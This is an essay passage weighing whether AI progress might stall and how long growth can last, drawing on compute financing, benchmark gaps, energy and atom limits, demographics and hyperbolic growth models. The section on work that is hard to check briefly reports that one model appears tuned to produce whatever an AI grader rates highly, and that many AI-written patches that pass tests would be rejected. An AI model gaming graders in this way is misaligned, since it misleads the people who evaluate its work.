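Companies can buy chips and electricity on this scale only while investors are willing to pay for them. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble more likely to spread. It also considered share prices stretched on some measures and dependent on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

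Suppose those profits disappoint in 2027. Share prices would fall, lenders would charge higher interest, and the cloud companies would cancel data centres they had not begun to build. Chipmakers would then postpone new factories, so computing power would be in shorter supply for years after markets calmed down. Some AI developers would fail or merge.

The existing data centres would remain, however, and their owners or creditors would have strong reason to rent them out cheaply. Cotra's range implies that growth in training compute accounted for between a third and a half of progress before AI sped up the research. If that growth stopped, progress would at first slow by about a third to a half of its old pace, and later by more, as researchers ran short of computing power for experiments. A crash could therefore slow AI progress for several years without stopping it. Progress would stall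 only if research also stopped, or if the next important advance needed a training run that nobody could afford.

### Work that is hard to check

A stall could also come from how developers train their models. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process rewards the successful attempts. This works best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, as it can with a Lean proof or a program that must pass tests. Nobody has such an automatic check for whether a business strategy is good or a research question is important.

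Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

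Programming has a similar gap. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. Mowshowitz writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

METR's best-known measure is the length of programming task that an AI model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The margin of error on the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, and nearly all the tasks are self-contained and easy to verify. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such figures with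 data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. It finds that the length of real task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

Growth can slow without stopping, and Hong's scores come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether the gap is closing. But some evidence suggests that gains depend on what developers train for. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that progress on three had accelerated since reasoning models arrived. Progress on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, had continued at a steady rate. Epoch suggests that recent training may not have focused on that kind of setting.

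Pretraining, though, is easy to check. A computer can calculate its loss, and a better model may produce better ideas for lowering it. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test improvements to training data in much the same way. So even AI with poor judgement might keep making pretraining better. It is unclear whether better pretraining would then supply the missing judgement. If it doesn't, AI could be brilliant at mathematics and code but still need people for much else, instead of being able to do most human work. This seems the most plausible kind of stall, because it doesn't require progress to stop everywhere at once.

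### If capability froze today

Suppose no company ever trained a model better than the best that exist in December 2026. The public would still get better AI for a while, because OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2's. Engineers would probably also get more out of existing models. On ARC-AGI-3, a different setup raised the same model's score from 70.3 to 100 percent.

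Prices could also keep falling. Mowshowitz notes that on most of the benchmarks OpenAI chose to publish, its new models cost far less than Anthropic's for the same score. Lower prices would make AI worth using for jobs where it costs too much today. Mathematicians could keep giving open problems to systems that can already prove famous conjectures. Companies that had barely started using AI could copy Anthropic, where AI now works alongside people or takes the lead in more than 90 percent of research and development.

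If AI progress stalled, most of the economy would probably stay recognisable. Models that fall short of Epoch's standard for its own staff would still need people to set their tasks, catch their mistakes and finish the work, so they are not advanced AI in the sense of doing most work as well as people do. But programming and mathematics would keep changing for years, and a forecaster who returned to projections from before ChatGPT would be wrong about both.

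The freeze might not last, either, because chips would still improve and researchers would know how the last generation of models had worked. If progress halted in 2028 because of a crash or a shortage of power stations and resumed in 2038, a thirty-year mortgage signed in 2026 would still have 18 years to run.

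## Why steady growth cannot continue indefinitely

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that growth of two percent a year would have to end eventually, even if AI never improved again. He thinks growth of a few percent a year cannot last another 10,000 years, though it feels ordinary because nobody alive remembers anything else.

### Running out of atoms

Karnofsky takes two percent as a fair guess at frontier growth. If the whole world economy grew at that rate for 8,200 years, it would multiply by

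1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

Karnofsky estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing a high figure for its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. This gives about 5 × 10⁶⁹. Nobody could have travelled beyond the galaxy by then without going faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

Karnofsky adapted the calculation from the economist Robin Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009). Hanson used a faster growth rate, that of the world economy, which was then doubling about every 15 years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) points out that at that pace, every atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's standard of living after only three thousand years. A lower rate only postpones the problem. At one percent a year, the economy would reach Karnofsky's figure in about 16,300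 years.

### Running out of energy

Growth in energy use would reach its limits much sooner. In a 2011 post on the blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy calculated how soon. American energy use had grown by about 2.9 percent a year since 1650. Murphy assumed 2.3 percent for the world, a convenient rate because it means a tenfold increase every century, and started from 12 terawatts (12 trillion watts).

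| What the world would be using | Years from 2011 |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight on land, with solar panels 20% efficient | 275 |
| All the sunlight on land and sea, with perfect panels | 400 |
| The Sun's entire output | 1,350 |
| The output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy | 2,450 |

Nuclear fusion would not help for long, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. After 400 years of steady growth, people would be releasing about as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. To radiate twice as much, the Earth's surface would have to be 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, times as hot in kelvin, or about 70°C instead of 15°C. Water would boil soon afterwards, as Murphy writes in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*.

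Murphy calls his own assumptions "deeply flawed", mainly because energy use should grow more slowly once the population levels off. Economic output can also grow faster than energy use. But if energy use stayed constant while output grew two percent a year, then after 500 years each unit of output could use only a twenty-thousandth of the energy it uses now, which is easier to imagine for software than for food or steel.

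### Three ways for steady growth to end

Karnofsky describes three alternatives to business as usual. In stagnation, growth slows and more or less stops. In an explosion, growth speeds up until it reaches physical limits. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic either kills everyone or destroys so much that the economy never returns to today's growth.

Daily life might look normal under stagnation, but incomes would stop rising, and people would have to argue over how to divide a fixed amount. Explosive growth would be brief, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit set by the number of atoms within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20. Karnofsky doubts that stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over the long run.

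Naudé (2026) makes a more speculative argument for collapse in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, comparing growth since about 1700 to a cancer that eventually kills its host. He expects growth to reach thermodynamic limits in under 400 years, or about 26 years after the invention of superintelligence. But a ceiling on energy use doesn't imply a collapse, since growth could level off before reaching it.

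*This can go on pt 1*, a reply to Karnofsky, proposes a fourth possibility, which it calls the simmer scenario, in which growth slows to between 0.2 and 0.5 percent a year and continues for 25,000 years, by which time people could reach another galaxy. The arithmetic allows this, since growth could average about 0.6 percent a year for the whole period if each atom could support an economy the size of today's world economy. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as the volume of space that people had reached, which increases with the cube of time. Its growth rate would be three divided by the number of years spent expanding, so after another 25,000 years it would be about 0.01 percent.

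Karnofsky's definition of stagnation includes growth that merely slows, so the simmer scenario is arguably a mild case of stagnation. Over an 80-year life, growth of 0.2 percent a year raises income by 17 percent, while growth of 2 percent multiplies it almost fivefold, so someone living through the simmer scenario would hardly notice any growth.

### Could quality rise without limit?

One objection is that goods can become more valuable without containing more atoms. A better film, for example, uses no more matter than a bad one. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection to Hanson on Econlib (2009), writing that "Economics is about value, not matter." Caplan suggested that everyone could preside over a simulated utopia, and saw no reason why growth in virtual goods should ever stop.

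In his reply, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky grants that a new experience could in principle be worth 10⁷¹ times everything the world now produces in a year. But a risk-neutral person who valued it that highly would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the gamble, they would probably all lose.

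Karnofsky then assumes, more generously, that the best second of your life is worth as much as the world's annual output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) For growth to continue another 1,200 years, each of those perfect years would have to become some 20 billion times better.

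*This can go on pt 2*, the sequel to the simmer post, objects that neither happiness nor willingness to risk death rises in proportion to economic value. Income per person in the Roman Empire was about a fiftieth of what it is in modern America, yet few Americans would accept a 50 in 51 chance of dying to avoid living there. The post also argues that intuitions about the distant future are unreliable, since an ancient Egyptian would have found it absurd that each person might one day produce 150 times as much.

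Statisticians calculate real growth by comparing consecutive years and multiplying the results. Thousands of small improvements could therefore add up to a factor of 10⁷⁰ without anybody valuing the last year 10⁷⁰ times as much as the first. Karnofsky avoids this difficulty by stipulating that two percent growth means two percent more of whatever is really valuable. Anyone who rejects that stipulation can believe that measured GDP will grow for much longer than he allows.

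Karnofsky asks why anyone should expect a trend a few hundred years old to last another 10,000 years. He says he never meant the argument as a proof that such growth is impossible. He also thinks people could create that much value only by re-engineering human experience, perhaps as digital minds. So even if growth did continue at two percent, daily life would not stay normal.

### How much this says about the present century

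Limits thousands of years away barely affect a forecast for 2100. By then, two percent growth would have made the economy a little over four times as large as in 2026, and growth of 2.3 percent would have raised energy use about fivefold. Both are far below the limits in Murphy's table. The calculations show that the present kind of growth cannot be a permanent law, but they don't show when it will end.

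Attempts to use this argument to date the end of growth give very different answers. If growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, it would have about a 1 percent chance of ending in any given one. Another approach treats 2026 as a random moment in a growth regime that began around 1800, which gives about a 25 percent chance that the regime ends by 2100. Nothing in the physics favours either assumption, so a forecaster needs evidence about what drives growth.

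Some of that evidence suggests a slowdown. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the world economy grew about six percent a year in the mid-1960s and around 3.5 percent in the 2010s. If growth rates fell as gradually as they had risen, world growth would be 1.8 percent in 2037 and 1 percent in 2082. This is only an extrapolation from a symmetrical curve, and the Center allows that growth might speed up again. Part of the decline, though, comes from slower population growth, which economists can study.

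### How falling birth rates could end growth

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines what happens if the population shrinks. It starts from the common view among economists that incomes rise because people discover new ideas. Everyone can use the same idea without making it less useful to others, so a larger population makes everybody richer because it has more people to discover ideas.

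In the simplest version of the model, the stock of ideas grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. A constant population then produces steady growth for ever. If the population falls by a constant percentage each year, the growth rate falls with it, and all the growth still to come adds up to a finite amount. Income per person approaches a ceiling:

*y*\* = *y*₀ × exp(*g* / *η*),

where *y*₀ is income today, *g* is its present growth rate and *η* is the rate at which the population declines. If both rates are 1 percent, the ceiling is about 2.7 times today's income.

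Ideas also seem to be getting harder to find. When Jones allows for this, the formula becomes

*y*\* = *y*₀ × (1 + *g* / (*γη*))^(*γ*/*λ*).

Here *λ* measures how strongly the number of people affects the flow of ideas, and *γ* measures how much a larger population eventually raises income. Jones uses a *γ* of about one third and values of *λ* between three quarters and one. With the same rates of 1 percent, income levels off only 60 to 90 percent above today's. Under business as usual, income would rise that much in 24 to 32 years and then keep growing. By Jones's formulas, about half of the remaining gain would come in the first 50 to 75 years, or in the first 85 to 133 if the population fell half as fast.

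Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes. A government could subsidise births, but in his model it can start too late to avoid this outcome. As the stock of ideas per person grows, an additional child's ideas add proportionately less to it, so there is less reason to encourage larger families. Once TFP growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. The Congressional Budget Office projects 1.1 percent for American business, so that threshold would still be some way off.

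Birth rates have fallen further since Jones wrote. To replace itself, a population needs an average of a little over two children per woman. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity is probably now below that level for the first time. Most of the recent fall has come in low- and middle-income countries. The Chinese news outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) reported in *新研究* (2026) that Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick's model projects a peak in world population of 9 billion in 2056. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projected a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

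Other economists doubt that fewer births must mean less growth. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, compared countries since 1950 and found that output per working-age adult grew faster in those with lower birth rates. The MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026) reports that one fewer annual birth per 100 people was associated with about 22 percent higher output per working-age adult after 40 years, and total output was no lower.

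Acemoglu and colleagues think companies short of young workers develop and adopt machines to do the work instead. Places with lower birth rates produced more labour-saving patents. The Second World War offered another test, because most of the soldiers who died were young men, while civilians of all ages died. Countries that lost more soldiers later had higher GDP per person, while those that lost more civilians had lower.

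These findings are good evidence that an ageing country need not become poorer, but they are a weak test of Jones's mechanism. A country with few births can import ideas from elsewhere, and the world's population more than tripled over the period. Jones is concerned with a decline in the total number of people who produce ideas worldwide, and comparisons between countries cannot show what effect that would have.

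Education might partly make up for a shrinking population. Bucci and Prettner extend the same kind of model to let parents have fewer children and educate each of them more, and find that under certain conditions growth can continue while the population falls. *The Child Quantity-Quality Trade-Off and Endogenous R&D in Economic Growth* (Yi and Zhou, 2025) also includes this choice, but its model economy still moves from ageing to stagnation. The result evidently depends on how much schooling can raise each person's output of ideas, and the length of a life limits the years anyone can spend in school.

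### What a society without growth would be like

Life on the way to Jones's Empty Planet might be comfortable, since people would be richer than they are now and would keep the technology they had. But once income per person stopped rising, the economy would shrink as fast as the population. At 1 percent a year, it would halve every 69 years. A government that only refinanced its existing debt would see that debt double relative to GDP over the same period. Towns would have more houses than households, and the average company would lose customers every year, so investors could no longer count on a growing market to raise most share prices.

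According to *Actually, the problem in the world is that there are too many rich people*, supporters of degrowth, who want rich economies to shrink for the sake of the environment, see low fertility as a necessary adaptation to the planet's limits. The Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* says a smaller population may reduce emissions, but would come far too late to make much difference to climate change in the near term.

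Jones does not present the Empty Planet as a forecast. Evolution or culture might favour groups with large families, and medicine might greatly reduce deaths. He also suggests that AI could produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising while the population falls. If AI progress stalled early and birth rates stayed low, the pension trustees' assumption that productivity will grow by 1.63 percent a year until 2100 could prove too optimistic.

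## What the historical record of growth suggests

Forecasters can't use physical limits to predict when steady growth will end, so they usually start from past growth. Their forecasts then depend on where the record begins. Since 1870, income per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year, through depressions, world wars and many major inventions. Over the past two thousand years, growth in the world economy has sped up from less than 0.1 percent a year to more than 2 percent. Forecasters who extend the American record expect the next century to be much like the last, while those who extend the longer record expect growth to speed up again.

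The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of the world economy has taken, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. The last column below converts each doubling time into an average growth rate.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
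| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

The next doubling had already lasted more than 20 years when the post appeared. Growth therefore seems to accelerate when measured from AD 1 but to slow when measured from the 1960s.

Part of the conflict arises because the American figure is output per person, while the table shows total output, which also rises when there are more people. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so nearly all the early growth in output came from population growth. Explaining the acceleration therefore requires explaining why the population grew faster and faster.

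### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation is a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) turned this into a testable economic model.

Output in the model is *A* × *p*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is the population. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. This means *α* is below one, and income per person falls as the population grows. Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that the population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the same income. Ashraf and Galor found evidence for this part of the loop. Between AD 1 and 1500, places with better technology and more productive land had denser populations, but their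 living standards were not significantly higher.

For the other part, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. As in the simplest version of Jones's Empty Planet model, technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Together, the two parts give

(1/*p*) × d*p*/d*t* = *c* × *p*,

where *c* is a constant. If the population is twice as large, it grows twice as fast.

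Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years. The population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until AD 1, and by about 2 percent a year around 1960. Annual growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people.

Two things can rise together for many reasons, so Kremer also compared societies that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By 1500, their technology ranked in the same order as their land areas, and so presumably as their original populations. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars, and then by Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania came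 next, with no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that chance alone would produce this order once in 120 times.

The test is clever, but it has only five cases, and a larger area has advantages besides more inventors, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's simplest model also predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, about a sixth of the estimate he uses, which is on the low side.

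### An equation that reaches infinity

Economists can apply the same idea to output, with a looser link between size and speed:

d*y*/d*t* = *a* × *y*^(1+*b*).

Here *y* is output, and *a* and *b* are constants. Dividing both sides by *y* shows that the growth rate, *g*, equals *a* × *y*^*b*. If *b* is zero, growth is steady. If *b* is one, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model of population. For any *b* above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the solution is

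*y*(*t*) = *y*₀ / (1 − *b* × *g* × *t*)^(1/*b*),

where *y*₀ and *g* are output and its growth rate today. The bracket shrinks to zero after 1/(*b* × *g*) years, at which point output becomes infinite. If *g* is 2 percent and *b* is 0.5, that takes 100 years.

| Years from now | Growth rate | Size of the economy (today = 1) | Size if growth stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
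| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 80 | 10% | 25 | 4.9 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 5.9 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7.1 |

After 20 years, the accelerating economy would be only about 5 percent larger than the steady one, a difference that a deep recession could hide. A couple of decades of ordinary growth are therefore weak evidence against this kind of equation.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and concluded, presumably as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

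### Roodman's forecast for 2047

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) applied the equation to gross world product, the output of the whole world. The data start in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. They end in 2019 at $74 trillion. Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or an invasion in one century would change the starting point for the next. He then simulated 10,000 futures from 2019.

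The median date at which output became infinite was 2047, plus or minus 16 years, and the modeled chance that this would never happen was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, and Roodman's own tests give reason to doubt this. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and the four figures since 1990 were all surprisingly low.

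The date depends heavily on the starting growth rate. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. Starting from that rate, with *b* at 0.55, close to Roodman's estimate, output would become infinite about 50 years after 2019. His smooth curve reaches infinity in 28 years because its growth rate in 2019 is about 6.4 percent. To stay on that curve, the world economy would have had to grow by an average of more than 7 percent a year from 2019 to 2026, about twice the 2000–2019 rate.

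No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the forecast cannot be literally true. The equation treats every innovation as spreading around the world instantly. Any delay would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. The equation also leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that the economy used up, simulated output soared and then crashed.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable and will eventually leave the range where the equation applies. A simple engineering formula predicts that a column will bend sideways infinitely at a certain load, whereas a real column buckles. Similarly, the growth equation may correctly imply that present conditions cannot last, but it gives no reliable date for the change and does not show whether it will be a boom or a collapse. The abstract of Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability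 distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, concludes that the world economy tends in the long run towards instability rather than steady growth.

Standard growth models avoid predicting infinite output partly by assumption. In Robert Solow's famous model, technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman shows what happens if people can invest in technology as they do in machines. Suppose that in one generation an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, which doubles output, and also doubles its technology, which doubles output again. The next generation can then invest four times as much, which is enough to triple every input, including technology. Output rises ninefold, to 36 times its original level.

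### Hanson's growth modes

Growth may also have been steady for long periods and then jumped. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output with three modes of growth:

| Mode | The economy doubles every | Dominant from about |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

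Hanson's model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, though the world economy has never doubled that fast. In the model, industry takes over from farming very gradually, so for a long time the actual growth rate is a mix of their two rates. The model fitted the data much better than an accelerating curve, with an average error of 1.7 percent compared with 10 percent.

Each mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it. If the next jump were of a similar size, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's dates for the jump range from 1976, which had already passed when he wrote, to 2120, depending on what he assumes the modes have in common. In the paper's abstract, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, predicts a new mode within a century or so, with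 the economy doubling every month or faster, but acknowledges that the data on the early eras are poor.

Two jumps are very few to generalise from. The model also makes 2020 the halfway point between farming and industry, when growth should have been halfway between the two rates, or about 5.5 percent a year, but the average since 2000 had been only 3.7 percent. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, his preferred model predicted that world output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. A simpler version, which just adds four exponential curves together, predicted 35-fold growth.

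Jumps would give people much less warning than a smooth acceleration. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode of growth first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by about a twentieth. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Before 2041, the statistics look normal because the new sector is still too small to affect the total.

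### How reliable the ancient figures are

Much of the evidence for early acceleration is guesswork. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. For earlier times, researchers have often estimated population by multiplying the area people had settled by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. This method shows slow growth as people moved into new continents, whether or not their technology improved.

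Modest errors in early population estimates can change the pattern of growth. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 percent between then and 1500. If there were actually 255 million people in AD 1, the rates would be 0.042 and 0.034 percent, and growth would have slowed.

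Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a one-off jump fits the record at least as well. The best archaeological data count slightly against steady acceleration. He also suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates how much innovation contributed to premodern growth.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that if the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are worthless, forecasters should use what they would have believed without them. He considers continuous acceleration the simpler theory, since a series of separate growth rates needs more adjustable numbers. It also fits the more reliable data since 1500 much better. Garfinkel answered that growth before modern times may have been too irregular to fit any simple curve, with a rough limit on its speed.

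Roodman also replied in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *b* equals one, as in Kremer's model, although any *b* above zero eventually leads to infinity. Roodman's own estimate of *b* for world output is about 0.55. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and even that all the episodes are over, but noted that Hanson's episodes also lead to an explosion if they continue. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

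Garfinkel's criticism removes much of the support for a smooth acceleration before 1500, but the world economy now grows more than twenty times as fast as it did then. Even a single jump around 1800 would show that a new way of producing things can raise growth enormously. However, it would be very little evidence of how often that happens, so someone who accepts the one-jump account has a weaker reason to expect another this century.

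### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's loop works only if higher output leads to more people, and in most of the world it no longer does. A fuller version of his model predicts this. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, people become richer, and at high incomes they have fewer children, partly because time spent on children costs more in lost wages and parents spend more on schooling. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. If population growth had kept rising by half a percentage point for every additional billion people, it would now be above 4 percent.

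Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the fall in birth rates can reconcile the long acceleration with 150 years of steady growth. While output still led to more people, growth could speed up. Once it stopped doing so, growth depended on how fast the number of people producing ideas happened to rise. In a version of the model by Charles Jones that Kremer discusses, technology eventually grows at a rate of

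*n* / (1 − *φ*),

where *n* is the growth rate of the population and *φ* measures how much existing technology helps people discover more. If *n* is 1 percent and *φ* is one half, technology improves by 2 percent a year, with no tendency to speed up. As *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out, models of this kind are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880.

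This account of the two records seems the most convincing, because it explains both with one mechanism and because the fall in births is well documented, even if ancient populations are not. On this account, Roodman's curve failed after 1990 because the loop had broken. The curve could become relevant again if AI makes it possible to turn output into researchers once more.

### A century and a half at two percent

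The case for expecting business as usual rests on how little the major inventions of the past 150 years changed the growth rate. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) lists electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones. All of them automated work, yet American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Someone in 1970 who knew this was coming might well have predicted that most workers would be obsolete by now.

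Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. Each one raises output for some decades, but its contribution fades once most firms and households have it, so growth would fall if nothing replaced it. AI might simply be the latest replacement. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible. In his paper's abstract, he also calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

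American growth has not been quite as steady as a straight line on a chart suggests. Syverson (2026) points out that earlier general purpose technologies, which are useful across the whole economy, sped up productivity growth, but only temporarily. American productivity growth slowed after the middle to late 2000s, for instance, and averaged about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. If income per person grew by 3 percent a year for a decade and then went back to 2 percent, people would be permanently about 10 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent, but the long-run growth rate would hardly change. An AI boom of that size would matter a great deal to a government with large debts but would still count as business as usual.

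It is also the record of a single country, which economists study partly because it has stayed at the frontier. A rich country that had fallen behind would show a less steady record. The nine or ten decades of steady growth also all came after the steepest part of the rise in growth rates. In Kremer's figures, growth in income per person went from 0.5 to 2 percent a year over the nineteenth century. A forecaster in 1900 who relied on the previous 150 years would have found no steady rate to extend.

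### The rising cost of steady growth

Steady growth has required a rapidly growing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity.

Computer chips show how research effort and growth have diverged. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a regularity called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate hardly changed, the average researcher's contribution to it must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was.

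Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern wherever they looked. Citing an earlier version of their work, the World Economic Forum (2017) reported that the number of people in research and development in the United States had risen more than twentyfold since 1930, while researchers' productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. To keep growth steady, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years. On their own, the two figures since 1930 imply that the economy's productivity growth fell by up to half despite the extra researchers.

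Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the explanation. They followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research had risen. Firms that patented more still grew faster, but the growth that remained after allowing for patents had declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can patent smaller and smaller improvements. The finding still matters for forecasts about AI, because millions of artificial researchers would relieve a shortage of ideas but would help less if firms have plenty of ideas and something else is holding back their growth.

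A review for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found considerable consensus that constant percentage gains in technology have tended to require more and more research. Corn yields and computer chips both follow this pattern.

That makes two percent growth a strange choice for a forecast in which nothing special happens. Doubling the research effort every 13 years until 2100 would multiply it about 50 times. If one worker in a hundred did research today and the workforce stayed the same size, every worker would have to be a researcher after 86 years. Countries such as India could train many more scientists, and better tools could make each scientist more effective, so growth may not slow for some decades. But the effort could not keep doubling forever with human researchers, especially if the population began to shrink.

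So without advanced AI, growth would probably slow, at least later in the century. A forecaster who expects two percent growth until 2100 is implicitly relying on something to supply the missing research. AI is an obvious candidate, as Jones suggests, but it would be a coincidence if AI supplied exactly enough to hold growth at its old rate. The actuaries who include AI in their normal forecast may be right for a decade or two, while AI is still one tool among many, but the past growth rate alone gives little reason to expect growth to stay at that rate for longer.

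### Which past cases to compare AI with

Many sceptics rely on what forecasters call the outside view. They set aside the details of AI and ask how often similar things have happened before. People have announced many technological revolutions, and over the past 150 years none changed the long-run growth rate. According to Roodman, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that such comparisons can improve predictions, at least about the immediate future.

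A forecast based on past growth depends on which technologies count as similar to AI, a choice known as the reference-class problem. A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* trials. Jones names nine inventions since the 1870s, from electric light to the internet, none of which raised long-run growth, so the rule gives AI a 1 in 11 chance of doing so, or 9 percent. But vacuum tubes, transistors, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet could reasonably count as one invention, which raises the chance to 1 in 7, or 14 percent. If the original list also includes farming and the first industrial revolution, both of which came before much faster growth, the chance is 3 in 13, or 23 percent. If the class is limited to technologies that can do nearly all human work, there are no past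 cases, and the rule gives 50 percent, which reflects only the lack of evidence.

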